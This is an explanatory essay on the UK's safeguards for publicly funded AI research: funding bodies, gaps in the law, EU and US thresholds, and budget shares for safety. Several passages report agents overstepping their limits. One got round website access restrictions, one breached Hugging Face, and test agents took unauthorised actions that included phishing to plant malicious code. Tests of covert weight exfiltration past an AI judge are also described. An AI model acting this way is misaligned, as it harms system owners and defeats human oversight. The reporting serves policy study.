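# Safeguards for advanced AI in publicly funded research programmes

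## What these programmes do and what could go wrong

A government AI research programme is research on or with artificial intelligence that a state pays for, whether through grants, contracts, investment, computer time or the salaries of its own scientists. Safeguards are the rules, technical measures and institutions meant to prevent or limit harm from that research. Ministers who promise proper safeguards and officials who write funding calls have to say which safeguards should exist, and the citizens who pay them are entitled to ask.

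The most recent British promise came on 30 November 2026, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems and called for international agreement on four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets them out. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

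Burnham addressed these guardrails to AI companies and other governments, but the British state also funds a good deal of AI research, and they apply equally well to a university laboratory on a public grant. They are aims, with no detail on how to meet them. For example, "Independent experts can check" doesn't specify who appoints the experts, when they check, or what happens if they find something bad.

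### Five ways to pay for research

Grants are the familiar way to fund public research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's largest public research funder, with £1.6 billion aimed directly at AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government broke up in July 2026. In June 2026 UKRI announced that its engineering and physical sciences council, EPSRC, would fund two university laboratories. One, led by University College London, will build open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The other, led by Oxford, will look for ways that AI can learn without vast centralised computing power. Each initially gets about £8 million, and UKRI is holding back the rest of a possible £60 million until an assessment in autumn 2026. This assessment is a stage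 gate, a review that a project must pass before the funder releases the next part of the money. UKRI says it is meant to ensure early progress and robust plans.

Scientists make the choice in this route. A peer review panel assessed applications to the call that led to the two laboratories, and DSIT's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* named Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, as the panel's chair. Such a panel is well placed to judge whether an idea is good, but judging whether a good idea is also dangerous is a separate task that someone has to be assigned.

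The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk, high-reward research, including work that a cautious panel might turn down. It leaves much of the choice to programme directors, specialists who pick an ambitious goal and fund teams to pursue it. One such programme, Safeguarded AI, set out to find mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. By design, funding decisions at ARIA depend more on one director's judgement than they do at UKRI.

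The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a laboratory inside government that tests advanced models and conducts and funds safety research. Its staff have built more than 80 automated tests of what models can do in a cyber attack. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, the institute chooses which risks to study by how severe they are, whether the most advanced AI makes them worse and whether a government body is the right one to work on them. Government priorities also influence the choice. A reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) placed the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister.

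Public computers are a fourth route, which is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. Verdict's *UK announces Sovereign AI fund to fast-track domestic AI startups* reported that six start-ups gained access to it at the launch of a state investment fund. The fund offers each start-up up to a million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI processor), enough to run 1,000 processors day and night for about six weeks. In these cases the computer time follows from a decision about something else. The start-ups got access through the fund, and the grant call for the university laboratories included AIRR time worth tens of millions of pounds, so the reviewers who judged the science were in effect allocating computer time too.

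That fund is Sovereign AI, the fifth route. It buys shares in British AI firms, up to £10 million at a time according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, and also awards development contracts. In November 2026 it took a stake in Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). The first two development contracts followed on 2 December. Arondite will get £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems, and Doubleword will get £2 million to make AI cheaper for government to run. Both companies keep the intellectual property they create (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*).

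According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite but do not normally pick its investments, and an investment committee makes individual decisions up to a set limit. The board of British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, gives the committee its authority. Exceptional cases may be referred to the board, according to another answer under the same title.

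UKRI, ARIA and British Technology Investments each have an independent board and an accounting officer, normally the chief executive, who is formally responsible to Parliament for the money (DSIT, 2026). Each body manages its own risks, but a project joins the department's top tier of oversight if it costs £500 million or more over its life, or if the department's investment committee deems it high-risk. The two university laboratories together cost about an eighth of that sum. Cost is a reasonable trigger for guarding against waste but a poor measure of danger, since a handful of people with a good biology model could do far more damage than an expensive building project. A cheap but dangerous project reaches the top tier only if the committee recognises it as high-risk.

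### Four kinds of harm

The first risk is misuse of results. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also cause serious harm if misused. In late November 2026 a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were still going on. The attack is an example of the harm, but it does not show that a public research programme contributed to it. AISI's cyber tests cover finding vulnerabilities and developing malware, and its researchers try to get the best possible performance out of each model, because a weak test would give false reassurance. The skills they learn in doing this would also be useful to an attacker. The institute keeps the details of its own work on dual-use science out of its published agenda.

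Harm can also occur during the research, if a system acts outside the limits its operators set. The risk is greatest with AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as code or web access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described a case from Australia in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. An OpenAI agent with the harmless task of finding information about public spending on medicines met access restrictions on a government website and found another way in, without being asked to. The Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider compromise, so the damage seems to have been small. But the case shows that an agent can break limits even when the person setting the task means no harm, so the good intentions of most publicly funded researchers don't remove the risk.

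Models can also be stolen or leaked. The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A thief gets the capability without paying to train it, and can remove any restrictions the developer added. AISI's evidence on this harm comes from tests rather than real incidents. In one test, an AI system has a legitimate job to do, and the evaluators see whether it can also smuggle out a model's weights undetected by a second AI system acting as judge. Success would show that the theft is possible under test conditions, but not that it happens in practice. A university laboratory that trains a powerful model also has weights that could be stolen, and probably has fewer people guarding them than a large company does.

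The last harm does not require advanced technology: public money can bring little public benefit, or be spent without anyone being clearly accountable for it. Under its contract, for example, Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output within 18 months. If it succeeds and government bills fall, the public benefits. If it fails, or if the savings are mainly in products the firm sells elsewhere, the public has paid for research whose results it does not own. Accountability could also become unclear. Eight days after DSIT published its statement on 14 July 2026, the government announced that it would divide the department's functions among other departments. Science went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for governing Sovereign AI is now split between the two, according to Raconteur's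 *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Two departments can oversee one fund, but each might assume that the other is doing so.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The evidence on these harms is uneven, and there is little of it on the most serious ones. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported on a letter from AISI that Burnham cited to the committee. AISI wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". It also believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but was "highly uncertain" about this. Funders therefore have to make decisions without proof that these systems are either dangerous or safe.

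Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. It takes two forms, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration applied this to the environment by stating that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. A research funder who accepts the weak form can require a laboratory to secure its model weights without first proving that someone is about to steal them. The weak form is hard to object to, partly because it leaves open what to do and how much to spend.

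The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe before it starts. Under this rule, the open-source laboratory in London would receive no money until its researchers had shown that nobody could use their future models to cause serious harm. The rule is attractive where a mistake would be permanent, as it would be in publishing a powerful model, because nobody can recall the copies.

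The standard objection, pressed hardest by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that the strong form can rule out every option, including doing nothing. For example, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in autumn 2026, will use AI to detect biological threats. Its backers cannot prove that the work will never yield a tool for making such threats worse, so the strong form rules it out. But stopping the work is also risky. Nobody can prove that a country without the laboratory would spot the next outbreak in time, so the strong form rules out stopping too. People who believe that the rule gives them clear guidance are usually looking at only one of these two risks.

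The reply is that precaution should be proportionate. The burden on the proposer should grow with the severity, irreversibility and plausibility of the harm, and the funder should weigh each precaution against its cost and the risks of the alternatives. The European Commission took this approach in its 2000 guidance on precaution, and also asked officials to revisit measures as the science changes. In the case of the biosecurity laboratory, the funder can pay for the detection work now, ask for evidence of safety before anyone trains a model on the most dangerous data, and apply the strong form of the precautionary principle only to the few steps that could be both catastrophic and irreversible.

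This seems right, but proportionality requires an estimate of how bad and how likely a harm is, and the evidence does not provide one. Someone has to make that estimate by judgement, so the choice of who makes it matters a great deal.

### Funder, promoter and overseer

A company that builds AI usually owns the model and employs the people who made it, so its managers can order a change. A state mostly pays others to do the work, so it influences them mainly through the conditions it attaches to the money. The state already sets such conditions for commercial ends. Several of the start-ups in the Sovereign AI launch, for example, signed agreements giving the fund right of first refusal on future investments. A firm that accepts those terms in exchange for support would probably also accept a reasonable safety duty.

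The general commitments are looser so far. In its AI strategy, UKRI undertakes to help the projects it funds develop AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate", which leaves open when they will be required. Sovereign AI's representatives have repeatedly said that the firms it supports must comply with "applicable UK law", according to a parliamentarian who questioned a minister about copyright in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*. Firms have to do that anyway, whereas a useful condition would require something the law does not.

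A state also has duties to the public that a company does not. Ministers answer to Parliament, accounting officers answer for regularity, propriety and value for money, and the National Audit Office audits the accounts and examines whether the spending was worthwhile. Taxpayers, unlike a company's customers, cannot refuse to pay for research they dislike, which is a good reason to expect more of public programmes.

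The same government funds the research, promotes the industry and oversees the risks. In autumn 2026 it gave £120 million more to AISI, which tests AI models, and £60 million more to Sovereign AI to invest in AI firms (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government offers to evaluate AI companies' models independently. The Cabinet Office houses AISI and leads the drive to get civil servants using AI. Some of the Sovereign AI fund's first staff were to come from AISI, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, and the fund's chair, James Wise, was to remain a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton.

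None of this shows that anyone has made a biased judgement. Some of it is sensible, since people who have tested models professionally should be useful to a fund that invests in them. There are also rules about personal interests. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) names the fund's managing partner, and a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament confirms that she must stand aside from decisions involving her own finances or relationships. But recusal works because someone else can take the decision. It can't resolve a conflict that belongs to the government as a whole, which wants the industry to grow and also has to say when a project is too dangerous.

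## Which laws and rules already apply

Parliament could settle part of this conflict by passing a law on what anyone, including state grantees, may develop, but so far it hasn't. No UK statute requires a university or company to get permission or run a safety test before training a powerful AI model. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, but none is dedicated to it.

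A programme manager who wants to know what binds a project has to look at general laws, most of which were written for other purposes. Which ones apply depends on whether the project will use information about people, send technology abroad, sell a licence or a stake, work for the armed forces, or release something in Europe. Each of these activities brings in a body of law. A project that does none of them may be under almost no legal restraint, however dangerous its model is.

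### The missing frontier AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the government said it would seek to put legal duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier AI. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, all but confirmed that no bill was coming, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). By March 2026 there was still no bill or consultation, according to *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a bill meant to make regulation better for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

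Ministers think regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, as Kanishka Narayan told Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this view to 2018 and through the National AI Strategy of 2021. The approach makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical scanner, because a regulator who already knows hiring or medicine can judge the harm. But rules that start at the point of use don't cover research, which happens earlier.

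Two parliamentary committees objected to this in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, pointed out that regulators currently have no power to test an AI system before its release or block it. The committee wants legal duties at every stage from design onwards, with prior approval for some high-risk systems. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the challenges in its field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That may well be true of privacy, but it has little relevance to a model that helps someone attack a power station.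 The government made no commitments by its deadline for replying to the committee, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The second committee, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, addressed research more directly. In November, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, one of which concerns training, internal use and containment, the stages at which publicly funded researchers do most of their work. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

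In September 2026 the UK government declined to back a ban on superintelligent AI but was "exploring" targeted action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the human rights committee, had proposed the ban in a bill that would prohibit any AI system that could seriously damage the country's security by disabling or evading the authorities. The bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into making such a system (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). These could presumably include time on a public supercomputer, so the bill would matter to research funders. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one, listed for its second reading on 13 November, was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While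 UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Narayan told the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He sounded more willing on 12 October, when he said "We will legislate wherever necessary." He announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro that a reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

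In his evidence of 30 November, Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill and to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but the 10 Downing Street account of his plans includes no frontier AI bill. The cyber bill will cover data centres and require organisations in scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so funders who pay for supercomputers should check whether it covers their machines. A manager who awards a three-year grant now should assume that no frontier AI law will be in force when the grant begins, and should include terms that can be changed if one takes effect before it ends.

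### General laws that reach research

Data protection law is the first that most projects will encounter. The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 apply whenever researchers handle information about identifiable living people, including text taken from the web. The law relaxes some rules for research but doesn't exempt it altogether. Researchers may reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, keep it for longer, and refuse some requests to see or correct it if granting them would seriously impair the work. They must still use no more personal data than they need and avoid causing substantial damage or distress. Outside approved medical research, they may not use people's data to make decisions about those people. If the work is likely to put people at high risk, the team must write an impact assessment before starting.

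Data protection law protects only the people whose data is used. A model that learned to design poisons from published chemistry papers might raise no data protection issue.

Copyright law also applies to training. Narayan has claimed that it makes developing a frontier language model in the UK illegal, and that this is one reason not to legislate. Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said the minister was "overstating the position". Developers can lawfully train on material they own or have licensed. If they use other material, they risk a civil suit from the rights holders, which is different from being forbidden to train. A university has a further defence, since UK law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for computational analysis if their sole purpose is non-commercial research. It's doubtful how far this defence applies when the researchers plan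 from the start to hand the model to companies. Copyright law protects authors and publishers, and a model trained only on licensed material can be as dangerous as any other.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block deals that give someone control over sensitive companies or technology. AI is one of the areas in which a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and a notifiable deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The Act can also affect universities, because ministers can call in transfers of assets, including intellectual property, that nobody had to notify. They first blocked a deal under the Act in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company on the grounds that the technology could have military uses. Because the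 Act is about who gains control, an ordinary research grant doesn't trigger it, and it gives ministers little power over a model that its makers post online for everyone.

Export control law covers sending military and dual-use technology out of the country, including by email or shared folder. Researchers need a licence to export technology on the government's control lists. Basic scientific research is exempt. The law defines it as experimental or theoretical work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. Information already in the public domain is also exempt.

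The research exemption does not cover work with a practical aim, even at a university. A theory of why neural networks generalise would qualify, but an agent that finds and exploits software flaws would not, and its makers would need a licence if the lists covered the technology. Unlisted technology can also need a licence if the researcher knows, or the government warns, that the recipient may use it for weapons of mass destruction or, in some countries, for military purposes. Officials drew up the lists around particular goods and techniques, so a general-purpose model that is good at something dangerous may fall outside them.

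Defence projects have their own rules. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive to its own organisations and staff. It applies five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Senior officers must answer for responsible AI in their part of the ministry, and project teams must assess ethical risks while a system is being developed, not just when it enters service. It is therefore one of the few British rules on AI that apply early enough to cover research. But it is departmental policy rather than statute, and it binds a supplier only through a contract. Arondite's £3.1 million for military software came through Sovereign AI, so whether the firm must follow JSP 936 depends on its contract, or on what the ministry requires before using the software.

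Other public bodies have softer guidance. In autumn 2026 the government published an AI risk management toolkit, which doesn't create any legal duties. It divides the risks into nine categories and, according to the law firm TLT (2026), encourages organisations to consider data protection and equality law.

### What European law leaves out

The European Union has a statute on AI, the AI Act, and new enforcement powers under it took effect on 2 August 2026. By 24 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, had sent leading laboratories formal requests for details of their security practices, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. The Act can bind a British university because it applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based, but it has two exclusions for research.

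Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If astronomers build a model to sort their own telescope images and use it for nothing else, it can stay outside the Act indefinitely.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service, whatever its eventual purpose. The exclusion applies to companies as well as universities, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a team that tries an experimental exam-marking tool on real pupils in real exams isn't covered, even if the tool isn't on the market. The Act conditionally allows such tests for some high-risk uses, including exam marking. The team must get a plan approved, obtain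 informed consent, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The rules for a model on the market depend partly on how much computation was used to train it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. These criteria are indicative, so a large model that can only do one narrow task does not count. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it considers equally risky.

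Public funders count computer time in GPU-hours, so a manager has to convert. Each processor in Isambard-AI can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, which is a reasonable assumption, then one GPU-hour yields

0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

At that rate, a project reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 70,000 GPU-hours and 10^25 after about 7 million. The million GPU-hours that Sovereign AI offers a start-up would take it well past 10^23 but only about a seventh of the way to 10^25. Most publicly funded projects in Britain will therefore stay below the level at which the EU's safety duties begin. They could still be dangerous, since computation, like cost, is a poor measure of danger.

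The UK also belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception for testing is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it depends on how a test could affect people, not on whether the test is a trial of the product. The convention does not cover national defence.

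The UK signed the convention on the day it opened but had still not ratified it in December 2025, when the civil society group ECNL urged the government to speed up ratification in *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). Ratification alone would not give universities new legal duties, because a treaty binds the state. Universities would have such duties only if Parliament passed a law or a funder wrote them into its terms.

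### American frontier laws and university research

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller developers must still publish basic information about the frontier models they release and report critical safety incidents.

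Many large research universities take in far more than $500 million a year, so the revenue threshold does not exempt them. The computation threshold does. By the conversion above, 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million GPU-hours, or all of Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 processors running for a year and a half. A government laboratory that relies on public appropriations might also fall outside the upper tier on revenue.

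New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, expressly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, closer to California's, including the $500 million threshold. A British funder whose grantees have partners in Illinois should check that state's definitions separately, because they may differ from New York's and California's.

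Federal proposals could also miss research. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other, more ambitious proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models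 and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress has not passed any of these proposals.

### Following one model from grant to product

Suppose a university in Leeds uses a public grant and 300,000 GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource to train a language model, then adapts it to rank job applicants. The training takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

No law on AI applies to the researchers while they are training the model. The EU's AI Act does not apply because nothing has reached the EU market. Copyright law does apply, as does data protection law if the training text includes personal information, as old job applications will. The researchers must also check the export rules before they give a colleague abroad access to the weights. Any further restraint has to come from the funder's conditions.

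Suppose researchers ask 200 volunteers in Leeds to apply for an imaginary job and use an AI model to rank them. Data protection law covers the volunteers' information, and the university's ethics committee will want evidence of consent under research ethics policy rather than a law on AI. If the researchers then ask an employer in Lyon to try the model on real applicants, the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act no longer applies, because the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use and this is a real-world test. The team would need an approved plan, the applicants' informed consent and a legal representative in the EU.

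The researchers then post the weights online. Nobody in Britain has to approve this, but the researchers should check the export lists before uploading, since the exemption for public information covers only what is already public. In EU law, the research exclusion ends when someone places the model on the market. A free download can count as doing so, but only if it is part of a commercial activity. A university that uploads a model once, with no business attached, has a good case that the upload is not commercial, but that case is weak if the university sells support for the model or releases it together with a spin-out company.

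If the release counts, the university becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, because the training used more than 10^23 FLOP. A genuinely open licence would exempt it from most of the paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act would not require it to test a model of this size for dangerous capabilities.

Finally, a firm in Lyon builds the model into software that sorts applications for employers, which makes the firm the provider of a high-risk system. Once the Act's duties for such systems take effect, the firm must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the product complies before selling it. It doesn't automatically take on the duties for the underlying model, but under the Commission's guidelines it does if it retrains the model with more than a third of the original computation (a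 third is about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP here), or if the university had clearly ruled out use in the EU and the firm went ahead anyway.

The firm therefore has the heaviest duties, though it may know very little about how the university trained the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complained that British law often places responsibility on organisations that use AI but are badly placed to spot its risks.

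### Should research be exempt?

One argument for exempting research is that it protects researchers' freedom. Officials who can license research can also refuse to license work that embarrasses them, and much of what we know about the dangers of AI comes from people who were free to look for them. I think this is a strong argument against controlling which questions researchers ask, but it is much weaker against rules on how they run experiments, since academic freedom doesn't entitle a chemist to vent fumes into the street.

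Another argument for exempting research is that most projects expose few people to harm, since a small model on a laboratory computer can't do much to anyone outside. This no longer holds when researchers give a capable agent access to the internet. In July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests on several models, and in 10 of 122 runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. According to Wright, in the worst case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, using fake identities and phishing emails to persuade a developer to approve it. AISI's security team noticed and contained the incident in about an hour. AISI is a government laboratory that specialises in these risks, and the tests were meant to make AI safer. An exemption that lasts until release would have covered everything that happened in them.

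Existing law deals poorly with AI agents that escape from a simulation and break into other computers. The EU's research exclusion does not cover real-world testing, but that exception concerns deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, so an escaped agent may still fall within the exclusion. In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is gaining access to a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorised, which is hard to apply when an agent breaks in without its operators intending it. The Council of Europe's wording would probably work better because it depends on what the testing could do to people.

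A university laboratory with £8 million can't employ a compliance department like OpenAI's, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow would drive out the independent researchers who scrutinise those companies. This is a good reason for keeping the duties light and exempting projects that pose no danger, but not for exempting a small team whose agent can break into other people's computers.

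Most AI research can stay exempt with little risk. The exemption should end when an experiment could harm people outside the laboratory, or when the model would be dangerous if stolen, whether or not anyone plans to release it. Deciding when a project has reached that point takes judgement, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest giving the job to a flexible regulator that oversees only the most advanced development. Britain has no such regulator, so for now the research funder has to decide.

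## Dividing the budget between building AI and making it safe

A funder's biggest safety decision is how to divide its budget between making AI more capable and making it safer, and it makes that decision before reading any applications. In Britain, it is surprisingly hard to find out how funders divide this money.

UKRI has most of the money. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £1,584 million for AI (the £1.6 billion before rounding), with about £1,133 million for government priorities and £452 million for innovative companies. The staged award to the two university laboratories, worth up to £60 million, is less than 4% of this. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year for AISI, slightly less than the £66 million of 2025/26, and described this as enough to maintain current operations. ARIA committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, according to *Developing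 a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024).

| Programme | Public money | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI's targeted AI funding | £1,584m | April 2026 to March 2030 | UKRI |
| AISI's planned budget | £240m | April 2026 to March 2030 | DSIT |
| AISI's extra money in the autumn 2026 Budget | £120m | Not stated | HM Treasury |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Four years, ending in 2027 | ARIA |
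| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Not stated | HM Treasury |

Ministers also quote other totals, which overlap with these. The government is spending £2 billion on its AI Opportunities Action Plan between 2026 and 2030, including AISI's £240 million and up to £500 million for Sovereign AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Up to £137 million for AI in science appears both in the government's account of the £2 billion and in UKRI's list of what its strategy will deliver, so adding the £2 billion to the £1.6 billion probably counts some money twice.

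AISI passes some of its money on to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on the safety and security of advanced AI. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, with grants of up to £1 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It began with £15 million from AISI and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had grown to £27 million. Adding that sum to the table would be a mistake, because part of it comes from companies and part from AISI's budget.

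The yearly figures are more worrying than the totals. UKRI's targeted AI money more than doubles, from £244 million in 2026/27 to £524 million in 2029/30, while AISI's planned budget stays at £60 million a year. For every £100 of UKRI's targeted AI money, AISI gets about £25 in 2026/27 and £11 in 2029/30. If the government spreads the extra £120 million evenly over the four years, the 2029/30 figure rises only to £17.

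AISI is still well funded by international standards. The government promised £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the institute. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 put the institute's total backing at £360 million, without saying over what period. That figure cannot include the £120 million added later. The same report put funding for AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million for the year. At the report's exchange rate, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times as much. This comparison leaves out relevant research that the United States funds through other bodies, such as its defence research agency, DARPA.

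### How ARIA changed its mind

Safeguarded AI shows how quickly a sensible safety budget can go out of date. Its first programme director, David Dalrymple, wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. Researchers would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and specify what counts as safe, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI would then propose a way of running the grid and supply a proof that it met the specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Checking a proof is comparatively easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so operators would not have to trust the AI that found it. They would still have to trust the model of the grid, because the proof doesn't cover any failure that the researchers left out.

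ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI for this work, then cancelled the award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he had expected, so many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive soon agreed.

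The £18 million went to another part of the programme, which builds open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives a further reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Nora Ammann, who wrote the plan and now directs the programme, wants to use the tools to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

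Stopping seems to have been the right decision, since a public funder shouldn't pay for something that companies will produce without its help. But the programme's purpose also shifted, from keeping powerful AI within limits to mostly using AI to make other things secure. A firewall mathematically proven correct would be very useful against attackers, including AI ones, but it would not help anyone detect whether a model was deceiving its operators. Whether the £59 million still counts as spending on AI safety therefore depends on how one defines the term.

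### One budget, two safety shares

The same difficulty arises with UKRI's much larger budget. UKRI lists explainable AI among the technologies in which it wants Britain to lead, and again under responsible and trustworthy AI, and both listings are reasonable. Suppose a university develops a tool that shows which part of a chest X-ray led a model to flag possible cancer. The tool helps radiologists catch the model's mistakes, and it also makes the model easier to sell to hospitals. Research on reliability is similar, because a system that fails less often is safer in some uses and more capable in nearly all.

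A narrow definition counts only money whose main purpose is to understand or prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most of this goes to AISI, which has £360 million for the four years if the government spends all of the extra £120 million by 2030. Measured against UKRI's AI money and AISI's together, the narrow share is

360 ÷ (1,584 + 360) ≈ 19%.

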